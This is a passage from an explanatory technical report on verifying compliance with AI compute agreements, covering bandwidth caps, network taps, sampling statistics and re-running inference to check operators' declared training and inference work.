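where T is the 12,000 tokens per second that a rack could process in unrestricted training, *S* is the number of racks per copy (16), *b* is the data per token at each crossing (about 8.2 KB after fourfold compression), *β* is the cap (125 MB/s) and *f* is the share of racks that hold the right part of the model (1/16). Each token crosses between racks 30 times, 15 times forwards and 15 times back. The result is about 380, and Lucid Computing gives 350 as its conservative estimate.

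Most of that slowdown comes from the router. With *f* equal to 1, the slowdown is only about 24. Lucid Computing acknowledges that the protection could shrink to roughly this level if the operator chose which racks shared a router, so it wants auditors to assign racks at random and reshuffle them regularly. The overall estimate also falls to 140 if stronger compression and an unusually narrow model both work, which is unproven. The company produced these numbers with an AI research tool. When it published the brief, it had not built the system or let anyone attack it, but it said it was working on a prototype for such tests.

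The design is much less effective for models that fit in one rack. At the brief's figure of 8 bytes per parameter, a rack's fast memory can hold everything needed to train a model of about 1.7 trillion parameters, more than twice the size of DeepSeek-R1. Lucid Computing leaves training inside a single rack to other methods, but argues that the cap and the router would still prevent several racks from working together efficiently. The table above suggests that racks could still do so, because at 1 Gb/s, exchanging DeepSeek-R1's gradients every 100 steps makes training only 11 times slower, and compression removes the delay. Random routing is also a weak obstacle here, because every copy of the model needs the same combined update and it does not matter which rack receives it first.

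On the brief's assumptions, a single rack could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in a year, so it would pass a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 months without sending anything through the cap. The same is true of any scheme with pods this size, and each new generation of racks shortens the time. An agreement with a fixed threshold would have to shrink its pods as hardware improves, but the industry is moving towards larger groups of accelerators with fast links.

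Compliant operators would also have to reorganise their services. Each rack could only answer inference requests, so web searches, code execution and other tools would have to run elsewhere. With random routing, the next message in a conversation would usually reach a different rack, which would have to process the whole conversation again. Operators also could not split the prefill and decode phases between racks, because the caches passed between the two phases are far too large for the cap. Lucid Computing says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research.

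### Outbound limits against theft

AI companies have their own reason to limit bandwidth, which is to prevent model theft. Someone who breaks into a data centre to steal a model has to get the weights out, and the weights are far larger than the text that users receive. Greenblatt proposed limits on outgoing data for this purpose in 2024. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (July 2026) describe such limits as part of the ASL-3 security measures that Anthropic set out in 2025 (ASL, or AI Safety Level, is the company's scale of precautions). This makes them the only limits in this section that a major AI developer has adopted. Anthropic applies them to its own network for its own protection, so it does not have to convince a rival that they work.

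A limit meant to prevent theft of a model's weights uses similar equipment but has to meet a different standard, because a thief needs only one transfer in one direction, while a training run needs exchanges throughout. Scher and Thiergart note that a 10-hour delay for each exchange of gradients might be enough to discourage distributed training, but a limit that let a thief take the weights in 10 hours would fail. The thief can also compress more aggressively. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work by Brown and a colleague, which found that about one bit per parameter is probably feasible because the thief can repair the damage with further training. For DeepSeek-R1 that would be 84 GB, which takes 23 hours to transfer at 1 MB/s but only 11 minutes at 1 Gb/s. A violator who compressed gradients this heavily would need extra time to repair the damage during the training run itself, which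 defeats the purpose of using more pods.

The two kinds of limit usually apply in different places as well. Scher and Thiergart expect an outbound limit to cover a whole data centre, where it has to allow enough bandwidth to send answers to all the users. For a site with 200,000 accelerators, nacicankaya estimates this at 75 GB/s, which is enough to send out all of DeepSeek-R1's weights in 18 seconds. A company therefore has to look for unusual transfers within the permitted total, or apply tighter limits to the machines that hold the weights. An outbound limit at the data centre's edge would not stop training inside it, but could hamper a training run that spans several sites.

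## Recording traffic with network taps

Network taps record traffic so that a verifier can later compare it with what the operator declared. A bandwidth cap, by contrast, slows forbidden training but provides almost no information about the work that continues under it. Baker and colleagues describe taps as one of six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. They also list designing and manufacturing suitable taps among the field's open problems, although existing equipment might be good enough.

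### How a tap copies and records a link

The simplest tap is a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass fibre with one input and two outputs. Most of the light continues to its destination, while a fixed share, such as 5% or 10%, goes down a second fibre to a recording device. The splitter has no power supply or software, and it does not delay the traffic. Adding an optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, stops the recording device from sending anything back into the link.

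An active tap receives each packet, copies it and retransmits it. It can therefore release packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite header fields that the sender could otherwise choose freely, which closes off some covert channels. However, traffic on the link stops if the tap fails.

nacicankaya proposes using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) as the recording device, a chip with circuits that engineers can configure after manufacture. Each packet has contents, such as part of a prompt or some gradients, and headers that hold addresses, sequence numbers and error checks. The device reads the headers to find where the contents begin and end, then hashes the contents and adds the time. It signs this entry with a secret key, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and sends it to the verifier's log. The operator keeps the original data and has to produce it if the verifier asks about a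 particular hash.

The device has to read the headers because nobody could later reproduce a hash of the raw signal. Operators do not normally keep headers, some of which contain random numbers, and changing a single bit changes the whole hash. The alternative is to store the headers too, which nacicankaya estimates would roughly triple the verifier's storage.

A log of hashes is much smaller than the traffic, but the saving depends on packet size. A 400 Gb/s link carries up to 50 GB per second. Amodo Design calculates that this would be about 595 million packets per second if every packet were the smallest that Ethernet allows. At 16 bytes per hash, the log would then grow by 9.5 GB per second, compared with about 88 MB per second for the 9,000-byte packets that AI data centres often use. Shorter hashes would save space but are unsafe at these speeds. With the smallest packets, two different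 packets would probably share an 8-byte hash within about ten seconds, compared with more than a thousand years for a 16-byte hash.

Other computers check later whether the traffic is allowed, so the device can stay simple enough for both sides to inspect. The operator can also put its own splitter on the outgoing link and see every bit that the verifier receives.

### At the edge of the data centre

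Taps at the edge record prompts, answers, staff logins and the instructions that start jobs. nacicankaya recommends installing these taps first and making them active. Users would not notice the small delay this adds, because a language model already takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token.

The cost estimate starts with a group of 32 servers that hold 256 H100s and run a model the way DeepSeek does. DeepSeek reports that a server generating output produces about 14,800 tokens per second, so 26 of the 32 servers doing this produce about 385,000. Services often send each token in a separate message with identifiers and labels, which takes about 250 bytes. At that size, the group sends 96 MB per second, or 0.77 Gb/s. Incoming prompts add less than 2 MB per second. A site with 200,000 accelerators has about 780 such groups and would send about 600 Gb/s.

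To allow for traffic that the calculation leaves out, nacicankaya multiplies this by 100. Recording 60 Tb/s would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers (modules that convert between light and electrical signals) at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, a data centre of this size that xAI built with the same type of server, cost about $9.3 billion. The equipment would therefore add about 0.01% to the cost.

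Only DeepSeek's speeds were measured, and they work out to about 1,500 tokens per second per accelerator. At the 10,000 tokens per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin use for newer hardware, the site would send 4 Tb/s. Images would also increase the traffic. In nacicankaya's tests on H100s, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per hour as a language model. If a token is four bytes of text, the image data is about five times as large as the text with its packaging. Either increase would fit easily within 60 Tb/s.

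A site that trains a model together with other sites might need more recording equipment. Two fibre pairs, each with 40 wavelengths at 800 Gb/s, can carry 64 Tb/s in each direction. But even ten times as much equipment would cost less than $9 million, or 0.1% of the facility's cost.

Price is therefore unlikely to determine whether edge taps are practical. The estimate covers only parts and leaves out the physical security needed to stop an operator from running a cable around the tap. It is also not based on real data about what crosses the edge of a large AI data centre, because nacicankaya could not find any. Reliability matters more than the price of the parts. At $2 per million tokens, the group of 256 accelerators would earn about $67,000 a day (nacicankaya's own rougher figure is $100,000), and a failed tap would stop all of that income, so the taps would need spare hardware that takes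 over automatically.

The operator also has to store the original data. At 600 Gb/s, that is 6,500 TB a day, but most of it is repetitive packaging around the tokens. The text alone would be about 100 TB a day, which a company of this size could afford to keep.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* turns the idea into a detailed design for an active tap. According to the paper, a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. For a large site, it suggests many smaller devices, perhaps one per pod, because an active tap that rewrites headers has to remember every open connection, and one central device would need an impractical amount of memory.

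### On the storage network

Taps on the storage network record the data that accelerators read and save, showing when a machine loads a model, reads training data or saves a checkpoint. Hashes of the transfers do not identify the data, so the operator has to declare what each transfer was and be able to prove it. Even without a declaration, the size and timing of the transfers are informative. A checkpoint of a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 0.7 TB at one byte per parameter or 1.34 TB at two, and an ordinary inference service does not need to keep saving new checkpoints.

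These taps would help most against an operator who secretly trains or runs an undeclared model. As nacicankaya acknowledges, they would not detect extra, secret use of a declared model, because the machines have already loaded it. An operator could also try to keep training data and checkpoints in the servers' memory, but the data would still have to enter and leave the building at some point, and an edge tap could record it there.

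Keeping a full copy of the traffic would take at least as much storage as the data centre has, but hashing all of it seems feasible. Storage traffic comes in bursts. DeepSeek's documentation for its file system shows peaks of about 40 GB per second and an average of about 3 GB per second. Several groups of servers can therefore share recording devices. The group of 256 accelerators has 128 storage ports of 200 Gb/s, or 25.6 Tb/s in total. nacicankaya assumes that the group uses 6% of this on average and provides enough equipment to record 12%, about 3 Tb/s. The operator would have to avoid loading models everywhere at once, and the taps could be used to check this.

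The parts for each group would cost between $35,000 and $60,000, mostly for FPGAs and optical receivers. This is 0.3 to 0.5% of the group's $12 million share of the facility. If the storage network has no fibre that suits a splitter, new transceivers add about $40,000 and raise the total to between 0.6 and 0.8%. An appendix to the same estimate gives 0.6 to 0.75% without new transceivers, but the parts it lists add up to that much only if the transceivers are included.

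### Between accelerators

The network between accelerators carries the strongest evidence of training, including the gradients, but it carries far too much data to record in full. Cisco (2026) puts the bandwidth of a rack at 3.2 to 12.8 Tb/s in a traditional data centre and at well over 100 Tb/s in the network between AI accelerators. In nacicankaya's example, the 256 links between one group of 256 accelerators and the rest of the site can together carry 205 Tb/s, counting both directions.

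If only some of the links were tapped, the operator could send hidden work over the others. The proposed solution is to put a passive splitter on every link but record only one link at a time. An optical switch connects the recording device to one randomly chosen link after another, so the operator cannot predict which transfers the verifier will capture.

Random sampling can be effective at very low rates. If a hidden job sends a fraction *p* of all messages, the chance of catching at least one of them in *k* random samples is

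1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a hidden job sends 1% of the messages, a random sample of 459 messages has a 99% chance of including at least one of its messages. In the production cluster that Jia and colleagues measured, the main messages between servers were up to 27 MB each, so storing 459 of them would take up to about 12 GB.

Low-communication training makes detection harder. In the experiment by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, DiLoCo reduced traffic about 100-fold. If the hidden job used it, its share of traffic would fall from 1% to about 0.01%, and the verifier would need about 46,000 samples, or 1.2 TB. That is still manageable over weeks or months. However, the formula assumes that the samples are independent and that the verifier can recognise an undeclared message in a sample. Many messages from one burst on one link would provide much less evidence than the same number spread over time.

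A captured block of gradients is a list of numbers without a label, so the verifier needs some help from the operator to identify it. nacicankaya suggests that operators add a short header to each transfer with the job, the type of data, the layer and the training step. The verifier could then have that part of the declared job recomputed and compare the results. Comparing hashes works poorly, because even a tiny rounding difference in the recomputed result can produce a completely different hash. The recording device might therefore have to store the samples themselves, including some of the operator's secrets.

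The estimated cost is about $25,000 for each group of 256 accelerators, or 0.2%. This includes $10,000 to $15,000 for the optical switch and $5,000 for an FPGA that records 0.01% of the traffic. The estimate does not appear to include much storage. If the device stores this sample unhashed, it would record 2.6 GB per second at full capacity, or about 220 TB a day for each group. The calculation above suggests that a verifier could keep a tiny part of this data and still have a good chance of catching a hidden job.

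nacicankaya considers taps practical if they cost less than 5% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Every cost in the table is an estimate for parts alone.

| Place | What a tap can record | Coverage | Estimated share of facility cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Prompts, answers, logins, job instructions | All traffic, as hashes | About 0.01%, at 100 times the expected traffic |
| Storage network | Training data, loaded models, checkpoints | All traffic, as hashes | 0.3 to 0.5%, or up to 0.8% with new transceivers |
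| Optical links between pods | Gradients and other exchanges between pods | Random samples | 0.2% |
| Optical links inside pods | Also activations and caches that pass between servers | Random samples | Up to 1.5% |
| Copper links inside racks | Exchanges between neighbouring accelerators | None without the manufacturer's help | No estimate |

### Light lost in the splitter

A splitter diverts some of the light from a link, which may tolerate little loss. Engineers measure this loss in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB halves the light, and losses along the link add up. According to nacicankaya, a 400 Gb/s link over single-mode fibre may stop working reliably after losing as little as 2.7 dB. Four connectors account for 1.4 dB of that, and 100 metres of fibre for another 0.04 dB. A splitter that diverts 10% of the light adds a loss of 0.56 to 0.76 dB, including splices and imperfections. This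 leaves a margin of 0.5 to 0.7 dB.

In theory, then, the link still works. But measurements from Meta's data centres, which nacicankaya cites, show that the amount of light received varies widely between links, and the weakest are close to failing. Lasers also fade with age. An extra loss of 0.5 dB would therefore cause more failures across a large site, and a brief fault on one link can interrupt a training job on thousands of accelerators. Operators will probably object to this risk more than to the price.

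Diverting 5% of the light instead of 10% roughly halves the splitter's basic loss, but also halves the light that reaches the recording device. A typical transmitter sends 1 to 2 milliwatts per channel, so a 10% splitter delivers 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts. A receiver demonstrated in 2024 needs about 0.11 milliwatts at this speed, so a 10% splitter would deliver enough light from most transmitters but not from the weakest. With a 5% splitter, the device would need a more sensitive type of detector, which manufacturers already sell. At the speeds of the newer 1.6 Tb/s links, the best published result nacicankaya found needs 0.33 milliwatts, more than either splitter delivers, so those taps would almost certainly need an amplifier.

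These receivers' sensitivities come from laboratory measurements and data sheets, but the claim that a complete tap would work is based on a calculation. nacicankaya lists whether it would work as an open question, including whether an amplified signal would be clean enough to read.

Whether a splitter can be used also depends on the type of fibre. Single-mode fibre has a core about 9 micrometres wide, which leaves light only one path. Multimode fibre has a core about 50 micrometres wide, so light can take many paths and the signal blurs over distance. Multimode fibre works with cheaper lasers, and operators have used it for short links inside pods, but at 400 Gb/s it reaches only about 100 metres. Multimode links have less light to spare, and no suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength they use. nacicankaya finds splitters feasible on these links only if they divert 5% of the light and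 the cable runs directly between machines without patch panels, and even then does not expect the recording device to get a usable signal.

The operator could replace the multimode parts with single-mode ones. This would take about 1% of the facility's cost as a retrofit, but only about 0.1% if the operator ordered single-mode parts from the start. The industry is moving to single-mode fibre for faster links, so the problem should shrink as operators replace their hardware. A government that expects to need taps could save money by asking for single-mode fibre in new data centres now.

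Google's pods are an exception because their links send light in both directions through the same fibre at the same wavelength, and separating the two directions for a tap loses a lot of light. The pods also use optical switches that take up much of the permitted loss. Other companies may adopt two-way fibres too. IEEE ComSoc's *OIF Launches 7 New Projects Targeting 448G Electrical Interfaces* reports that OIF, a standards body for optical networks, has started a project on two-way links for AI clusters. If these links use one wavelength for both directions, as Google's do, they will be just as hard to tap.

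### Copper links and very large pods

Copper has no equivalent of the optical splitter. At today's highest speeds, an electrical signal can lose up to 45 dB in transit, which leaves about one part in 30,000 of its power. Reading such a weak signal requires a chip that reconstructs the original data, and nacicankaya considers two places to put that chip.

Traffic could be recorded at the switch that connects the accelerators, where the data already exist in digital form. The manufacturer could add an output that copies a sample of the traffic to a recording device. This would not delay the traffic, but it would require a new version of the switch chip, which only the company that designs the chip can make. Traffic could also be recorded at a retimer, a chip that cleans up and repeats a signal partway along a cable. Current retimers each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay. They do not normally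 give access to the data inside, so their manufacturers would have to add an output. With either approach, manufacturing could not begin for at least a year.

This gap in coverage is growing. Even if an agreement required taps on every optical link in a building, they would record none of the traffic inside NVIDIA's 72-accelerator racks.

 nacicankaya expects NVIDIA's planned NVL576 system to be able to train a model of today's frontier size in a single rack. Google's pods leave a similar gap, because a whole training run can take place on links that are hard to tap.

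According to IEEE ComSoc's *Can microLED Optical Interconnects Break the High Bandwidth Memory and Scale-Up Bottleneck*, copper often reaches only a metre or two at top speeds. Optical links may therefore soon replace it between accelerators in larger pods. This would make tapping easier only if the links had enough light to spare, which manufacturers have no commercial reason to provide.

Until then, a verifier would have to rely on the edge and storage taps to monitor work inside a rack. The instructions, data and finished model that cross those taps amount to much less than the traffic inside the rack, so the operator has a better chance of disguising them.

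### Encrypted links

A tap on an encrypted link records scrambled data. Encryption does not hide how much data passes or when, so bursts of gradients may still be noticeable. The hash also remains a valid record, but the operator has to keep the encryption key as well as the original to show later what the data were.

Sources disagree about how common encryption is at the edge. nacicankaya expects much of the traffic there to be readable already, because companies usually decrypt users' connections at separate sites closer to the users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* expects it to arrive encrypted, because companies also encrypt data that travel between their own sites. It therefore recommends placing the tap inside the building, behind the gateway that decrypts the traffic. This placement is safer because it works whether or not the traffic arrives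 encrypted, but the verifier then has to check that no cable bypasses the gateway to reach the accelerators.

Encryption inside data centres was still unusual in April 2026. According to nacicankaya, Google, Amazon and AMD do not encrypt the links between their accelerators. An operator that does use ordinary encryption has the keys on its servers and can hand them over after a session ends, when they no longer protect live traffic.

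Trusted execution environments are a bigger obstacle. These are sealed areas of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot read, and customers use them to keep their data secret from cloud companies. If the keys exist only inside the sealed area and the chip deletes them afterwards, the operator cannot decrypt the recorded traffic.

NVIDIA plans to extend this protection to its processors, accelerators and NVLink. Encryption noticeably slows data transfers on its H100 generation, and nacicankaya expects efficient encryption across a whole cluster to arrive with the Rubin generation at the earliest. Rubin is NVIDIA's 2026 hardware, so readable internal traffic may soon be less common than when nacicankaya wrote.

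An agreement could require operators to leave the tapped links unencrypted. Customers would then lose one protection against the operator, though the taps might reveal an operator who sent customers' data out of the building. The compliance check could instead run inside the sealed area, but a rival state would then have to trust the company that made the chip. An active tap could also decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic as it passed, but this would add complexity and some delay. Leaving the links unencrypted is the simplest option, and it is easier to agree on before customers come to depend on encryption.

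### Taps already in use

Financial markets have used similar equipment for years. Rules such as the European Union's MiFID II require complete, precisely timed records, and some traders have reasons to hide what they did. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, has disclosed that it uses dozens of FPGA-based devices to capture the traffic of traders who keep servers in its buildings. One commercial product records 100 Gb/s, timestamps packets to within 100 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and has 60 TB of built-in storage. Other products handle up to 400 Gb/s.

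nacicankaya takes this as evidence that taps already work between parties who distrust each other. It is good evidence that the hardware can keep up, but the situation differs in one important way. An exchange installs taps in its own building to watch its tenants. In an AI data centre, the verifier would install them in a building that belongs to the party it is watching, which has far more opportunity to tamper with them or run cables around them.

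Hardware used on classified networks offers a precedent for securing the tap itself. The German company Infodas makes an FPGA-based network card that German, EU and NATO authorities accept for information classified up to SECRET. Staff load the final circuit design in a secure facility after the chip leaves the factory, which makes it harder for the factory to hide a useful backdoor. But a tap used under an international agreement would have to satisfy rival governments, not just allied ones.

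### Measurements and prototypes

The most detailed published measurements are of the hashing stage. Amodo Design connected two servers with a 400 Gb/s link. One generated artificial packets, and the other, with 32 processor cores, hashed their contents as they arrived. The fastest methods kept up with the full speed of the link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but none of them did when packets were 512 bytes or smaller. This limit matters less for gradients, which travel in large packets, but an operator could send small packets to overwhelm the recorder. A verifier could treat long floods of small packets as a violation.

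The artificial traffic came from many different addresses, which let the server spread the work evenly across its cores. Amodo Design wants to investigate whether real AI traffic would spread as evenly. A few very heavy streams might overload some cores while others sat idle. The test also used a direct cable rather than a splitter, so it did not examine the optical problems.

Using ordinary servers to record every link would take up too much space. Each link would need its own server, about 9 centimetres high in the rack, so recording all 256 links in nacicankaya's example would take 256 servers to monitor 32 servers. Random sampling avoids this because only the chosen link needs a recorder.

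Another difficulty is that the fastest methods in the test, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key. If the verifier keeps the key to itself, the operator cannot recompute the hashes to check that the device is not leaking secrets. Sharing the key with the operator would allow this check, but the hashes may then no longer protect against forgery. BLAKE3, the method in the test that works without a key, reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets.

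FPGAs may solve both problems. nacicankaya calculates from published tests of individual circuits that twelve SHA-3 circuits could handle 410 Gb/s using about 13% of a mid-range FPGA. SHA-3 is a standard hash that needs no key. Amodo Design also considers FPGAs promising because they take up less space, but it had not yet tested one when it published its results.

Less is public about complete taps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the hardware developer Ulyssean prototyped a physical tap in 2025 and that Amodo Design prototyped one in 2026, but give no designs or results for either. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from mid-2026, describes an ongoing pilot that combines taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 accelerators. According to *Fides*, an open-source simulation of a tap that hashes packets, Amodo Design's own status report apparently graded work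 on new types of taps as "not started".

Nobody has yet published a test in which skilled attackers try to defeat a tap on a working AI cluster. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month programme that could provide one. The programme's attackers will try to route traffic through hidden channels, flood the monitoring equipment and tamper with the hardware. The company has promised to publish the failures as well as the successes.

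## Turning recorded traffic into a finding both sides accept

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call network taps a similar but more involved approach than bandwidth caps. Much of the extra work begins after the recording, because a log of hashes means nothing until someone compares it with the original data. The verifier wants to make that comparison, and the operator does not want the verifier to see its data. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a procedure for the hardest case, in which two rival governments suspect each other of both cheating and spying. (Cankaya is also the author of the tap estimates published under the name nacicankaya.)

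### From declaration to verdict

The procedure has seven steps:

1. The operator declares which models, code and data its accelerators use. It also keeps a manifest, a list that links ranges of hashes to particular jobs, such as the answer to one request.
2. Taps hash the traffic in groups of packets. Both sides store the hashes, so the operator cannot later swap a record for a more innocent one.
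3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random, possibly months later.
4. The operator sends the originals to an isolated cluster inside its own building, with the details needed to repeat the computation.
5. Computers in the cluster check the originals against the hashes and the manifest. They re-run the work, compare the results and check whether the rules allow it.
6. Only a verdict leaves the cluster. If there is no problem, it can be as short as a list of the hashes checked.
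7. The verifier adds up any traffic or chip time that the declared work does not explain.

The tap cannot detect where one answer ends and the next begins. In an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, each hash covers 150 packets with one token each. If answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave one after the other, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the operator has to supply both. Hashing more packets together leaves fewer hashes to store but makes each check more work. With one hash per month, a single check would require re-running a month of work.

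Very small groups would also endanger the operator's secrets, because the verifier could hash likely phrases and look for a match. *Fingerprinting* calculates that one specialised chip could identify a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. It recommends sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 packets together.

An operator that cannot produce an original matching its hash fails the check outright. A re-run that gives a different result is more ambiguous, because the operator may have lied about the job or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the computers in the isolated cluster disagree with each other, the cluster releases no verdict and an investigation begins. A dishonest verifier could deliberately cause such disagreements to leak information one bit at a time, so the two sides need to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

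Cankaya points out that operators have less reason to fear detection if they can blame any anomaly on a malfunction, but that a verifier who treats every bug as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. He suggests finding the common causes of false alarms in advance and agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or intent. The draft does not spell out this series and treats it as partly a political question. This is a serious gap because a finding is of little use if the operator can dismiss it as a glitch.

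### How many records to check

Re-running everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so the verifier checks a random sample. If a share *s* of the records breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them, the same formula as for messages on tapped links gives the chance of picking at least one violation:

P = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

With *s* = 0.0001 and *n* = 50,000, P is about 99%. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so a larger site does not need more checks. The last column of the table assumes every record takes the same amount of computing.

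| Share of records that break the rules | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance | Equivalent at a site with 200,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 460 | 2,000 accelerators |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 | 200 accelerators |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 46,000 | 20 accelerators |

These checks take little compute. In Cankaya's example, a site with 200,000 accelerators uses a 13-billion-parameter model to answer 17 billion requests a day, or 85,000 per accelerator. Re-running 50,000 of those requests at the same efficiency would take one accelerator less than a day. With a model 100 times larger, it would take about 60 accelerator-days.

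A small share of a large site's activity can still be a lot, since 0.01% of 17 billion requests a day is 1.7 million. Hidden work that would occupy twenty accelerators matters little if the agreement is about large training runs, but it could matter a great deal if the agreement forbids certain uses of a model, such as help with weapons.

The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every violation it picks. If it recognises only one in ten, the chance of detection in the first example falls from 99% to 39%, and the verifier needs 500,000 checks to get back to 99%. Some violations are hard to recognise because the operator has described the computation truthfully. When a permitted model gives forbidden help, its output matches the re-run exactly, so a person or a program has to judge the text itself. Reinforcement learning is similarly hard to recognise, because generating practice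 attempts is real inference. The verifier might notice that the operator keeps declaring new versions of the weights, but only if the rules require the operator to declare each version.

False alarms matter just as much. If one honest record in 10,000 fails its check by accident, 50,000 checks produce five false alarms on average. If 0.01% of records are violations, the same checks also find five real violations on average. The error rate therefore has to be far below the share of violations the verifier hopes to detect.

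Finally, the sample must come from a complete set of records, and the operator must not be able to predict which records will be chosen. If both conditions hold, even a moderate chance of detection may be enough to deter a government that wants to stay in the agreement. Such a government would expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection times the damage from exposure exceeds the expected gain. The threat of detection does little to deter a government that is about to leave anyway.

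### Why re-running gives slightly different results

Computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. The order on an accelerator depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests it processes together), which changes with demand.

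*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured these differences in models that turn text into numbers for search engines. Changing the batch size shifted the results by up to about 0.0000001 at 32-bit precision and 0.0001 at 16-bit precision on a GPU. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results, so the differences came from the conditions rather than chance.

A tiny difference changes the hash and can also change which of two closely ranked tokens a chatbot picks, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that gave the model Qwen-3-235B the same input 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different outputs.

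Their own method tolerates small differences. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software usually adds random noise and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise. If the operator and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise, so an honest operator's tokens should differ from the verifier's only because of rounding. For each token, the verifier calculates

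δ = (*ℓ*ᵥ + *T*·*g*ᵥ) − (*ℓ*ₒ + *T*·*g*ₒ)

where *ℓ* is the model's score, *g* is the noise, *T* is a setting that controls how much the noise counts, *v* is the token the verifier gets and *o* is the token the operator recorded. The result is zero if the tokens match, small if the choice was close and large if the operator's token was implausible. The verifier averages the results over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold measured on honest runs. It can feed in the whole answer at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

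Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter. It detected a slight change in *T* on Qwen3-30B-A3B less reliably when the honest runs came from two types of accelerator, because the verifier then had to tolerate a wider range of differences.

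This is strong evidence that a verifier can detect an operator who routinely runs a different model. A violation limited to rare, short answers is harder to detect, because each answer has few tokens to average over. One of the comparisons measures detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would mean 500 false alarms in 50,000 checks. Verifying a treaty would require a much stricter threshold and therefore more tokens per check.

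A second version of the method compares compressed copies of the model's internal activations and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model. But the operator has to record this extra data, and a match shows only that the declared model could have processed the text. The operator could have produced the text some other way and run it through the model afterwards.

A tolerant comparison also leaves the operator some freedom to alter its outputs without failing the check. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that tolerance is often unnecessary. Popular inference software gives identical results under identical conditions, unless it uses operations that add numbers in whatever order they become available. The operator therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model between chips, the software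 versions and the batch size, which is the only one of these that changes during normal operation. With this information, Cankaya's software reproduced the rounding errors of several types of NVIDIA accelerator without using the same hardware.

Exact matching would make rounding errors useful as evidence, because the errors would depend on the declared hardware and settings. But the emulator is an unoptimised proof of concept, demonstrated on a 4-billion-parameter model. Operators could instead use software that gives the same result at any batch size. According to *Fingerprinting*, DeepSeek has released such software for a large production model and reports little loss of speed. This may be easier for new systems, while emulation would help with existing ones.

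*DiFR* and the emulator both deal with inference, which covers the main task under an inference-only agreement. An operator allowed to do some training would also have to let the verifier re-run training steps.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs, could eventually replace re-running. Karvonen and colleagues consider them impractical for now, citing an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. Cankaya is more optimistic, because the same system can prove a pass over about 2,000 tokens in 803 seconds. The 18 days come from multiplying that time by the number of tokens, as if each needed a separate proof. On Cankaya's figures, 50,000 proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 465 accelerator-days, which is manageable for a large site. However, the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they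 do not exactly reproduce an accelerator's rounding.

### Checking without a shared chip

The verifier cannot rely on hashes from the operator's chips, because the chips could leave out a forbidden job. A software monitor that the operator could falsify has the same weakness. But the operator does not want to expose its model weights and customers' data to the verifier's chips, which could leak them.

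A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but it is very hard to prove that a chip has no hidden functions. Cankaya cites researchers who created a backdoor by changing only the chemical make-up of parts of a chip, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. A jointly trusted chip would also need a trusted supply chain, which would take years to set up.

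The Secure Gateway Device in *Fingerprinting* does not need such a chip. Each side supplies its own processors and uses optical splitters to observe what the other side's processors send. Cankaya calls this "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*.

As an active tap, the device first overwrites exploitable header fields. The new values must be random and neither side may choose them, so each side commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other cannot control the result.

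The verifier's processor then hashes the contents and sends the hashes out over a separate fibre. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything on that fibre, and the operator compares it with hashes of its own copy of the traffic. The processor could still hide a signal in the way it sends correct hashes, so the operator's equipment receives the hashes and resends them to remove any such signal. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the operator has not changed them. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical parts, such as fused-glass splitters, which they can inspect under a microscope.

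The isolated cluster works in a similar way. Cankaya proposes using at least three separate groups of computers in it, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Every group receives the same data, and the cluster releases a verdict only if they all agree. Re-running a large model takes fast accelerators that nobody can fully inspect. A small trusted computer therefore gives them the inputs but withholds the result the operator claimed, so that a compromised accelerator cannot simply copy it.

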